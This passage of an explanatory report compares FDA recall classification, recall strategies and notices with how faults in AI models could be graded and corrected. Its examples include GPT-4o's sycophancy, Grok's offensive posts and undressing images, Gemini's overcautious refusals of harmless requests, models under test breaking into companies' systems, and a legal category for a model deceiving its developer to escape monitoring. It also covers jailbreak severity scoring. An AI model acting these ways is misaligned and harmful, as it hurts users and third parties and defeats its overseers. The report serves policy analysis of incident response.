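Class II is for products that may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or that have a remote chance of causing serious harm. In GAO's example, defective bags had exposed knee, ankle and hip implants to oxidation, which could make the implants wear out early and lead to another operation. Class III is for products that are unlikely to cause harm. One manufacturer had printed the date of manufacture on a breathing circuit's packaging instead of the expiry date, so any user misled by the label would have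 thrown the product away too soon.

Devices also have risk classes, which run in the opposite order from recall classes. Class I devices, such as bandages, carry the least risk, and Class III devices, such as pacemakers, carry the most. A harmless misprint on a pacemaker's box could therefore lead to a Class III recall of a Class III device.

Class II includes both a device that will probably cause a brief rash and one that may very rarely kill. Some faults don't clearly fit any class. Slight but permanent hearing loss, for example, is not reversible but may not count as serious. The definitions also have no term for a probability between "reasonable" and "remote".

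Regulators in the EU and the UK grade defective medicines on similar scales. Their grades apply only to quality defects, such as a contaminated batch.

| Grade | FDA recall class | EU class for defective medicines | UK class for defective medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Potentially life-threatening or a serious risk to health | Life-threatening or serious risk; act immediately |
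| 2 | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | Could cause illness or wrong treatment | Could cause harm or wrong treatment, but not serious; act within 48 hours |
| 3 | Harm unlikely | No significant hazard; recall for other reasons | Harm unlikely; act within five days |
| 4 | None | None | No recall; use with caution |

The EU definitions contain no equivalent of "reasonable probability". Read literally, they would put a defect that could kill one patient in a million in the first class, while the FDA's would put it in the second. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because European regulators also consider likelihood when they assess a defect. The UK medicines regulator has attached a time limit to each grade and states the grade in its alert, so pharmacists learn at once how fast to act. The FDA attaches no such time limits to its classes, and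 it usually assigns a class after the recall has begun.

### How the FDA's grades work in practice

Of the 3,934 device recalls that GAO analysed, the FDA put 350 (9%) in Class I, 3,468 (88%) in Class II and 116 (3%) in Class III. GAO's breakdown by specialty suggests that Class I recalls are concentrated among devices that people's lives depend on. Class I accounted for 93 of the 261 recalls in anaesthesiology, which includes ventilators, but only 2 of the 500 in orthopaedics. The scale is much less useful for deciding which of the other recalls to check first, because nearly all of them are in Class II.

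In fiscal 2024, the FDA took an average of 32 business days from the start of a Class I recall to classify it, down from 45 in 2020. According to the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), the local recall coordinator should recommend a class within five working days of receiving the firm's information. The hazard committee then has two working days, and the recall unit normally needs two more. Even if the firm uses all 10 of the working days it has to report its action, the total is only 19. FDA officials told GAO that manufacturers don't always provide all the required information early on, which delays classification.

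By then the firm has usually told its customers about the fault, so the grade comes too late to shape the first notice and mainly affects what the FDA does afterwards. A Class I recall generally extends to consumers or users, a Class II recall to retailers and a Class III recall to wholesalers, though the FDA allows other arrangements. A Class I recall can also lead to an inspection to find the root cause. The grade also determines where the agency sends its limited staff. Officials told GAO that they often skip reviewing firms' progress reports and visiting customers because they have to concentrate on Class I recalls and the early stages of the process. The Class I recalls that the FDA had closed took an average of 632 business days from start to termination, so a grade issued on day 32 can still guide most of the supervision.

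A high severity grade does not guarantee a strong remedy. The FDA classified the recall of the silicone breathing tubes as Class I in September 2022, nearly two years before the manufacturer told customers to stop using them. FDA officials told GAO that they have no legal authority to make a manufacturer follow their recommendations on how to carry out a recall it started.

### Grading jailbreaks

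AI developers have no common scale for faults in general, but some have begun to draft one for jailbreaks. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model prompted a US export-control order, after which Anthropic suspended the model. The company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria for judging such reports. The company was drafting the criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

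Capability gain is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for. Ease of weaponization is high if the jailbreak works on the first or second try and low if it takes skilled prompting and many attempts. Discoverability is high if the technique is already online and low if finding it takes specialist knowledge.

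After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a more detailed draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An evaluator scores the four criteria and assigns CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the evaluator may raise but not lower. The evaluator might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

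Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the design to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Adding scores makes sense if each point represents a multiplication of the risk, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But it also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 each for breadth and ease, and 0 for discoverability, while another scores 1, 1, 2 and 2 on the same criteria. Both total 6, but the first would help experts do severe damage and is known only to a trusted researcher, while the second gives many people a slight advantage. The FDA's Class II has the same weakness of giving different kinds of risk a single rating.

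Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and if a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have counted. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would get CJS-0. A drug that damages the liver is no safer because other drugs do the same, but misuse is different because an attacker who loses one tool can use another. The drawback is that this can let standards slip across the industry, since every widely available model that gives away a dangerous capability lowers the score of the next jailbreak that unlocks it.

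It also matters who grades the fault. Anthropic tested the disputed jailbreak itself and found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On those results the capability gain would be close to zero, but the company was judging a fault in its own product. A few days before Anthropic's proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had recommended that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce and grade reported jailbreaks. CNAS also proposed four criteria. Three (universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it could spread) overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an extended task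 that the model carries out alone.

Many jailbreaks would never reach a grader under either proposal. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and Anthropic's new reporting channel for Fable 5 covers only cybersecurity. The severity scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it can't grade a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, or a fault such as sycophancy that needs no attacker.

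### Incidents that the law makes reportable

Lawmakers have defined which incidents AI developers must report, but a legal threshold only separates reportable incidents from the rest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights and the other from loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses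 the same term, and lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

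An incident can meet one definition and not the other. If a chatbot's flattery contributes to one user's death, that may be a serious incident in the EU, but it would normally fall outside all four of California's categories. If a model deceives its developer and switches off its monitoring but harms nobody, the case may be reportable in California without meeting the EU definition. Neither law ranks incidents above the threshold, so a serious incident with one death has the same legal label as one with 500.

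### Counting the people exposed

California's figure of 50 takes into account the number of people harmed, while the definitions of the FDA's recall classes contain no minimum number of patients. The FDA does use the number of people exposed to work out how likely each of them is to be harmed, and it considers how widely a firm has distributed a product when it reviews the recall strategy.

Grading a fault by the probability that it harms any one user seldom gives absurd results for medical devices, but it can for AI models. Suppose a faulty implant in 2,000 patients has a 1 in 100 chance of seriously harming each of them. The expected number of serious injuries is 2,000 × 0.01, or 20, and the FDA would have good grounds for Class I. If a faulty chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000, and has the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, the expected number is 500,000,000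 × 0.00001, or 5,000. The probability for any one user is remote, which points to Class II. The chatbot would get the lower grade even though it would be expected to seriously harm 250 times as many people.

For products with as many users as ChatGPT, it is better to base the grade on each user's probability of serious harm and record the expected number of people harmed next to it. "Reasonable probability" could instead mean the chance that the product seriously harms anyone. If each of *N* users independently has a probability *p* of serious harm, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which for ChatGPT exceeds 99% even when *p* is only 1 in 100 million. Almost any fault with some path to serious harm would then be in Class I, so the grade would be useless for deciding which faults are urgent.

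The rate of 1 in 100,000 is an illustration and not an estimate for GPT-4o. Nobody has published the actual rate.

### A grade for the GPT-4o update

The FDA's six factors can also help grade the fault in the GPT-4o update. The first, existing injuries, helps little here because OpenAI reported none in either of its two accounts. The accounts differ on the hazard. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that sycophantic conversations could be uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing. On 2 May, it added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Someone who graded the fault from the first account alone would have considered little beyond temporary distress.

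The second and third factors make the case look worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, about a later update, lists psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance as areas for improvement. Users with such problems in April 2025 may have been more vulnerable to flattery and less able to recognise it, which is the kind of masking that the FDA's committee looks for. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, and who asked for and received affirmations from ChatGPT that celebrated hunger and dizziness. Nobody was hurt in that exchange, but it shows that the fault extended to potentially life-threatening situations.

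Two careful graders could differ on likelihood even if they use the same data and expect the same number of injuries. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500,000 users, or 1 in 1,000, are in an acute mental health crisis and that the update seriously harms 5,000 of them, or 1 in 100. The first grader looks at all users, finds a risk of 1 in 100,000, calls it remote and chooses Class II. The second follows the instruction to pay particular attention to those at greatest risk, finds a risk of 1 in 100 among users in crisis and chooses Class I.

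Graders could also disagree about cause. A person who stopped taking medication after ChatGPT praised the idea might have stopped anyway, and the previous version was also somewhat sycophantic. A grader who counts only the additional harm from the update will estimate a lower probability than one who counts every harmful conversation.

Class II is easier to defend given what OpenAI had made public by 2 May. There was clear evidence of distress and a plausible route to serious harm, but there were no documented injuries and no estimate of how often harm occurred. The FDA put the recall of the warming blankets in Class II even though they had burned patients. A Class II grade for GPT-4o should still have been provisional. The FDA expects its hazard committee to reassess a product at least every two weeks while new injury data keep coming in. OpenAI had already completed the rollback, but a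 later grade could still have affected how urgently it dealt with the milder sycophancy in the version it restored.

### Harm to people who never use the model

The FDA's definitions for grading a fault concern people who use a product or are exposed to it. If an AI model helps an attacker disable a hospital's computers, a patient there may never have used the model, and it would be a stretch to call that patient "exposed" to it. The FDA's committee does consider misuse, but mainly to establish whether the people harmed had used the product as directed.

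For misuse, a rough estimate of the expected harm is

E = A × s × V

where *A* is the number of attackers who have the jailbreak and try to use it, *s* is how much it increases each one's chance of success, and *V* is the number of people seriously harmed in a successful attack. Suppose 10 attackers each target a different hospital, the jailbreak raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points, and a successful attack seriously harms 200 patients. The expected number of victims is 10 × 0.02 × 200, or 40. The model's 500 million ordinary users don't enter into the calculation.

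Anthropic's criteria cover the first two quantities fairly well. Discoverability affects how many attackers there are, capability gain affects their chance of success, and ease of weaponization affects both. A broader jailbreak also allows more kinds of attack. But no criterion measures the number of victims. Anthropic requires severe potential consequences for the highest capability score and lets evaluators raise the final level for especially dangerous results. Otherwise, a jailbreak that threatens one company's website could score the same as one that threatens a region's hospitals. A separate scale for how many people are hurt, and how badly, would fill that gap.

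A model can also harm third parties without any attacker, as when models under test broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. To estimate this kind of harm, a grader would replace the number of attackers with the number of runs in which the model has access to outside systems, and *s* with the chance of a harmful action in each run. The grader would therefore need separate estimates for harm to users, harm through misuse and harm from the model's own actions. The highest of the three should set the grade, because an average would understate the danger of a jailbreak when the model was safe for ordinary users.

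## Choosing between a patch, a restriction, a rollback and a withdrawal

Once a firm knows how dangerous a fault is, it has to choose a remedy. Makers of medical devices can correct the product where it is, or remove some or all of the units. GAO notes that an insulin pump allows several of these remedies. The pump's software uses continuous glucose readings to calculate and deliver doses, so a recall can mean correcting the software or the pump itself, or removing the pump. A corrected pump can stay on the market after the FDA terminates the recall.

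Drug makers can't repair a tablet after it has been sold, so they have fewer choices. They can recall the bad batches, as they did with valsartan, or stop selling the drug. A milder option is to keep the drug on sale but narrow its approved uses. The FDA did this in February 2007 with the antibiotic telithromycin, which had caused severe liver damage in some patients. The agency removed sinusitis and bronchitis from the label but kept pneumonia, a more dangerous illness for which the risk could still be justified. Such a restriction works only if doctors follow it, because they may legally prescribe a drug for uses not on its label.

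### An app update that was a recall

On 12 February 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app for users of the company's t:slim X2 insulin pump. The new version could crash, and the phone would then relaunch it. According to Brusco (2024), this cycle kept repeating and caused excessive Bluetooth communication, which drained the pump's battery. A pump with a flat battery delivers no insulin, so its user can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

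Tandem had a corrected version of the app ready on 18 March, five weeks after the release, and wrote to customers on 26 March. By 15 April the FDA had received reports of 224 injuries, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. The title is slightly overstated, since a report does not establish the cause of an injury. The recall covered 85,863 devices and the FDA put it in Class I, but customers only had to update the app and did not have to return their pumps.

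FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* records that on 9 August Tandem warned that batteries were still draining for some users after the update to version 2.7.1. The company released version 2.8.2 on 20 August. On 9 October, according to the FDA's recall database, it asked customers to uninstall and reinstall that version. The correction took almost eight months from the faulty release, although each new version could reach a phone in minutes.

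### Recalls, enhancements and changes approved in advance

Most software updates are not recalls. Under the FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014), a change to a device is a recall if it remedies a violation of the law. A device that fails to perform as its maker claimed is generally in violation, so bringing it up to the claimed standard is a recall. Improving a device that already meets that standard is an enhancement.

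One of the agency's examples is a blood test with a promised sensitivity of 95%. If the test has slipped to 90%, restoring it to 95% is a recall, but raising the sensitivity to 98% when the test already works as promised is an enhancement. Similarly, software that enlarges an infusion pump's display because users asked for it is an enhancement, while software that fixes a pump's failure to display its drug-delivery settings properly is a recall.

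The size of the change doesn't matter, and an enhancement may even make a device safer. But a firm can't avoid scrutiny just by calling a change an enhancement, because the FDA has a say in whether a correction the firm reports is a recall.

This test could also help classify corrections to general-purpose AI models. Instead of looking for a legal violation, an assessor could ask whether the model behaved as its developer had publicly said it would. OpenAI's Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic, so the rollback of GPT-4o would count as a recall, while a new version with better knowledge of chemistry would be an enhancement. However, a developer that promised very little would seldom have anything to recall, and promises about behaviour are much harder to check than a claimed sensitivity of 95%.

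Retraining an AI-enabled medical device can alter how it performs on every patient, and the FDA traditionally expected firms to make a new submission before such a change. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a firm describes the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the firm can later make those modifications without a new submission. The plan doesn't alter the test for recalls, so a firm that uses a pre-approved change to remedy a violation is still conducting a recall.

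Before these plans were available, firms rarely reported retraining. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through the FDA's approval documents up to July 2023. Firms had updated 101 of them, but reported retraining on new data for only six. The most common update, in 55 devices, was an additional prediction task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. The count includes only updates that went through a new FDA approval, so it misses smaller software fixes.

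Wu and colleagues also tested the effects of retraining. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from one of three hospital sites, then retrained each on 5,000 X-rays from another. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Retraining raised the AUC at the new site by 0.075 on average but lowered it at the original site by 0.176. In the worst case, one model's AUC at its original site fell from 0.878 to 0.610. A firm that tested the retrained model only at the new site would have seen only the improvement. The retraining used only the new site's images and a fixed number of steps, and a more careful procedure might well have lost less.

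General-purpose models carry the same risk. A developer that trains a model to stop giving one kind of bad answer also has to test many other kinds, including those nobody complained about.

### A toolkit for hosted models

Retraining and testing take time, so developers also need quicker measures. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out five groups of these measures for models whose developer still controls access.

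A developer can limit who uses a model by blocking some users or allowing only those on an approved list. It can limit how often they use it, for example by capping prompts per hour. To limit the model's capabilities, it can filter outputs, give agents less autonomy, stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose) or shorten the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. It can also limit how the model is used by banning high-stakes applications or tools such as web browsing. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting its power supply or destroying it. The developer may also refuse to redeploy the model until an independent reviewer approves.

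Developers can combine these measures. A company might cut off most customers but let hospitals and emergency services keep using the model with tighter filters. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures such as filters and a high one for shutdown.

The list has no separate entries for the two steps OpenAI took with GPT-4o, a new system prompt and a rollback. Rollback appears mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service. This is probably because the list is meant for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. A new system prompt would be weak protection against that, and the previous version of the model might also be able to help design one.

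The measures fit into a process with four stages, which O'Brien and colleagues adapted from cybersecurity:

- In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who may order a shutdown and agrees fallbacks with customers.
- In monitoring and analysis, it gathers evidence from tests, logs, users and the news, and separates real incidents from false alarms.
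- In execution, it alerts the authorities and other developers, contains the harm and then works on the cause.
- In recovery and follow-up, it tests the repair, decides whether to restore service, informs customers and reviews why it missed the fault.

For example, the developer might set its threshold at clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous pathogen. If it found such evidence, it would call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. Disabling that person's account would contain the harm unless the design was already circulating. To remedy the problem, the developer would change the model so that it no longer gave such help.

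Some triggers could be automatic. In one hypothetical scenario, the service shuts down for all but essential users once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. This trigger would work well for a model that suddenly produced nonsense, but probably not for one that users liked, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### How companies and authorities respond in practice

The toolkit lists what developers could do, while Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied what companies, courts and others did, according to news reports. They took 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry, and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every action taken after the incident. The model found no actions in 2,803 entries. It then sorted the actions in 6,893 of the remaining entries into 32 types,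 assigning up to five types to each entry.

The table shows the share of classified entries that had each main response. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest share among the three databases. The shares overlap because one incident can have several responses.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or police action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
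| Reporting of the incident | 29.2–42.1% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other financial remedies or limits on sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Restrictions and withdrawals appear in about a fifth to a quarter of the classified entries. Their share of all incidents would be lower, because the table leaves out entries with no reported response. But some shutdowns and rollbacks may be missing from that row, because they can also fall under "incident response and recovery", which appeared in 28–31% of entries in the two smaller databases.

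To check the model's sorting, two people classified 300 entries without seeing its labels. They agreed on 66% of the labels that either of them had used, while the model agreed on 76% with one person and 81% with the other, so it was about as consistent as a human. But all three had only the names of the types, not their definitions, so this agreement does not prove that the labels are right.

Popchanovska and colleagues warn that news reports cover lawsuits and fines more than engineering work. Journalists may never hear about a developer quietly editing a system prompt. Some of the reported actions were promises that the company may not have kept. The figures are better evidence of what the public learns about AI incidents than of how often developers choose a patch over a rollback, and they don't measure whether any response worked.

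### Four measures in use

Late on 7 July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought outdated instructions back into use. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Grok began to post antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. xAI disabled Grok's public text replies the next afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. It identified the responsible lines by taking instructions out and observing the effect, and later removed them.

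According to xAI, the language model itself was not at fault. If so, changing the instructions removed the cause, whereas OpenAI's new system prompt for GPT-4o only reduced the symptoms of a fault in the weights. The immediate disruption was small because users lost only the chatbot's written replies, and only temporarily, but many people had already seen the offensive posts.

Restricting a feature took longer. In late December 2025 X users began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Many innocent users lost access, but abusers could still use the tools if they paid. Five days later X announced a block for all users, including subscribers, on editing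 pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reporters could still obtain such images from Grok's separate app afterwards.

Two years earlier, Google had responded to a fault in an image tool by pausing the affected feature completely. It added image generation to its Gemini app on 1 February 2024. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, but without exceptions for requests where a range made no sense, so some pictures of German soldiers of the Nazi era showed people of colour. The tool had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. On 22 February, within days of the first widespread complaints, Google stopped it from generating any images of people. The pause worked at once, but lasted much longer than the couple of weeks suggested by Google's head of AI, Demis Hassabis. Google began to restore the feature on 28 August, after 188 days, with a new image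 model and at first only for some paying users.

The oldest of the four cases is Galactica, Meta's science-writing model. Its public demo lasted three days in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Meta had trained the model on 48 million examples of scientific text, but users soon got it to write false papers and an encyclopedia article about bears in space.

Withdrawing the demonstration caused little disruption because hardly anyone relied on it. O'Brien and colleagues compare the demonstration with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted abusive messages in 2016 and lasted 16 hours. They worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model once many other products depend on it, particularly if customers can switch to a less cautious competitor. Neither Google nor X had to shut down a whole model in the later cases, so those cases don't test this prediction.

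### How each measure can fail

A harmful edit to a system prompt is as easy to make as a repair. In May 2025, two months before the antisemitic posts, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised stricter reviews, which evidently did not stop the faulty update in July. A skilled user may also be able to override the prompt.

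Filters block harmless requests along with dangerous ones. In 2023 Midjourney banned the word "arrested" from its image prompts to stop fake pictures of politicians in handcuffs, which would also have stopped a history teacher from illustrating the arrest of a suffragette. Classifiers, like the one Anthropic added for Fable 5 in 2026, are more discriminating than a list of words, but most of the requests they block can still be harmless when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

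People can often get around limits on users or features by another route, as they could with Grok's separate app. These limits can also break software that customers have built on the model. If a developer halves the context window, for example, any program that sends texts longer than the new limit will stop working.

Rollback has the same problem when the older version lacks a function that customers have begun to use. It also brings back the old version's faults, as happened with GPT-4o's milder sycophancy, and discards the update's improvements. If the developer doesn't know what caused a fault, it can't assume that the earlier version is free of it. In such cases, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing earlier versions as well.

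Restoring an agent's old model may not restore its old behaviour. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that agents increasingly change their own prompts, memories and tool settings as they work. To undo an update, a developer therefore needs a record of these parts as well as the model.

Even a perfect rollback doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If an agent has emailed confidential files to a stranger, restoring the previous version won't retrieve them. Lonkar recommends trying each update on a small share of the work first, which is called a canary deployment. If 10,000 agents each send 20 emails a day, a faulty update to all of them leads to 200,000 suspect emails in a day, while an update to 1% of them leads to 2,000.

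Someone then has to repair the damage. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents could do this themselves. They collected 1,130 judgements from people comparing pairs of repair plans for invented incidents. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones that would prevent a recurrence, although they often disagreed. Li and colleagues trained a scoring model on these judgements and used it to choose among an agent's proposed plans. In 50 test tasks, which included recovering files and stopping malicious programs, the agent with the scoring model was rated 120 Elo points above the agent alone, which means that people would prefer its repairs about two times out of three.

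That is useful progress, but the tests assumed that something had already detected the harm, and a preferred repair is not always complete. The preference for quick fixes may also be unwise where the same fault could recur. For example, after a malicious software update, disconnecting the computer from the network stops the immediate damage, but the attacker may still have the passwords.

The table compares the main measures for a hosted model. Speed is counted from the decision to act and excludes the time needed to notice the fault.

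| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Side effects | Faults it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minutes, plus time to find wording that works | Very easy, even by accident | Can change unrelated answers | Bad instructions; a fault in the weights, as a stopgap |
| Safety classifier | Immediate for a new threshold, longer for a new classifier | Easy | Blocks harmless requests | Dangerous requests or answers that a filter can recognise |
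| Limit on users or frequency | Minutes | Easy | Shuts out or slows innocent users | Misuse by known users; harm that grows with volume |
| Restricted or paused feature | Often hours | Easy to switch back on, but the repair may take months | Legitimate uses stop; other channels may stay open | A fault confined to one feature |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Easy if the developer keeps both versions | Old faults return; dependent software may break | A fault that came with an update, if the earlier version is acceptable |
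| Full withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Easy unless the developer destroys the model | Everyone loses the service, and products built on it may fail | A severe fault with no known cause or no safe earlier version |

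## Telling those affected and reaching every copy

A remedy helps only the people it reaches. Tandem's corrected app, for example, did nothing for pump users who never installed it. In the United States, a firm that recalls a drug or device therefore draws up a recall strategy, a plan for whom to contact, how to contact them and how to check that they acted.

### Planning how far a recall goes

Section 7.42 of Title 21 lists five factors that shape a recall strategy: the result of the health hazard evaluation, how easily people can identify the product, how obvious the fault is to users, how much of the product remains unused, and whether essential products will stay available. The FDA reviews the strategy and may recommend changes, but the firm doesn't have to wait for the review before starting the recall.

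The strategy sets the depth of the recall, which is how far down the supply chain it extends. A recall may stop at wholesalers or retailers, or it may reach consumers and other users. The strategy also states whether the public needs a warning. The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent cases where other ways of preventing use of the product seem inadequate. A warning can go to everyone through the news media or to a narrower group, such as doctors or hospitals.

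Finally, the strategy sets the level of effectiveness checks, in which the firm contacts recipients to verify that they received the notice and acted on it. The firm contacts all recipients at Level A, more than 10% but not all at Level B, 10% at Level C, 2% at Level D and none at Level E.

A small sample can show that a recall is going badly, but it can't identify every recipient who failed to act. Suppose a firm notifies 5,000 pharmacies and 500 ignore the letter. A Level D check covers 100 pharmacies and will find about 10 of the 500, which is enough to reveal the problem but leaves about 490 unidentified. With few recipients, a sample may not even reveal the problem. If 5 of 50 hospitals have failed to act, a Level C check of 5 hospitals chosen at random has a 58% chance of missing all of them.

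### What a notice has to contain

According to eCFR's *Recall communications*, a recall letter should be brief and identify the product precisely, including lot or serial numbers. It should explain the reason for the recall and the hazard, give specific instructions, and offer an easy way to reply. The firm should mark the letter and envelope "urgent" for Class I and Class II recalls, leave out promotional material, and write again to anyone who doesn't respond. Recipients should pass the notice on to their own customers where necessary. The rules are dated, with telegrams still among the accepted formats and a prepaid postcard as the suggested way to reply.

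In the EU, Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation sets similar requirements for field safety notices. A notice must identify the device, in particular by its Unique Device Identifier, and the manufacturer. It must clearly explain the malfunction and the risks "without understating the level of risk", and list everything users need to do. The manufacturer must write it in the languages each member state requires. Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer must also send a draft to the authority for comment before issuing the notice.

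The US rules rely on each recipient to pass the notice on, so fewer people get it with each additional link. If 90% of recipients at each of three links forward the notice or act on it, the notice works for about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of the people at the end of the chain.

### The Philips breathing machines

In June 2021 Philips Respironics recalled millions of machines that treat sleep apnoea by blowing air into the user's airway, along with some ventilators. The foam that dampened the machines' noise could break down, and users might then inhale particles or harmful chemicals. The FDA classified the recall as Class I.

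Most of the sleep apnoea machines were in people's bedrooms, and Philips often didn't know who had them because patients had usually obtained them from medical equipment suppliers. It relied heavily on those suppliers to tell patients about the recall and on patients to register their machines on a website. On 10 March 2022, almost nine months after the recall began, the FDA concluded that these efforts had been inadequate and that many patients were probably still unaware of the hazard. It ordered Philips to notify patients and others within 45 days. Because the order required notification rather than a recall, it is consistent with GAO's finding that the FDA ordered no device recalls in this period.

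GAO notes that the FDA received over 500 reports of deaths associated with the recalled machine between 2021 and its removal from the market in 2024. These reports don't establish that the foam caused any of the deaths. To take round numbers, if 5 million people used the machine and 1% of them died each year, there would be 50,000 deaths a year even if every machine were sound. Publicity about the recall also gave families and doctors a reason to report deaths that they would not otherwise have linked to the machine. The reports may also have missed deaths to which the foam contributed, so the number of victims could be higher or lower than the number of reports.

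FDA officials told GAO of cases in which the agency wanted other manufacturers to contact patients, but the manufacturers thought it was enough to contact the patients' doctors. The FDA could only encourage them to do more. Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025), lawyers at a law firm that advises device makers, see the FDA as having more leverage than this implies. In *Recalls*, they point out that the agency can issue its own press release, and report that manufacturers usually reach an agreement with it. But some of the groups GAO interviewed said that conflicting statements from the agency and the manufacturer can confuse people.

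The agency has also tried to warn people sooner. In November 2024 it began a pilot in which it can issue "early alerts" about potentially high-risk devices before classifying the recall. In one case GAO describes, the alert came three business days after the manufacturer started its recall.

### How long recalls stay open

During a recall, the FDA asks the manufacturer for regular status reports on how many customers it has notified, how many have replied and how much of the product has come back. The agency can also make audit checks by phone, email or visit. Once the manufacturer considers the work done, it asks the FDA to terminate the recall. The agency is supposed to do so within three months if it agrees that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts.

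Of the 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 2,433 (62%) were ongoing when GAO analysed them. Many of these were recent (1,553 had begun in the last two years of the period), but 880 were older. The FDA had terminated 1,408 recalls. Manufacturers said the remaining 93 were complete, but the FDA had not yet terminated them.

| Recall class | Recalls terminated | Average business days from start to termination | Range |
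|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98 | 632 | 162–1,210 |
| II | 1,252 | 479 | 33–1,242 |
| III | 58 | 396 | 42–1,094 |

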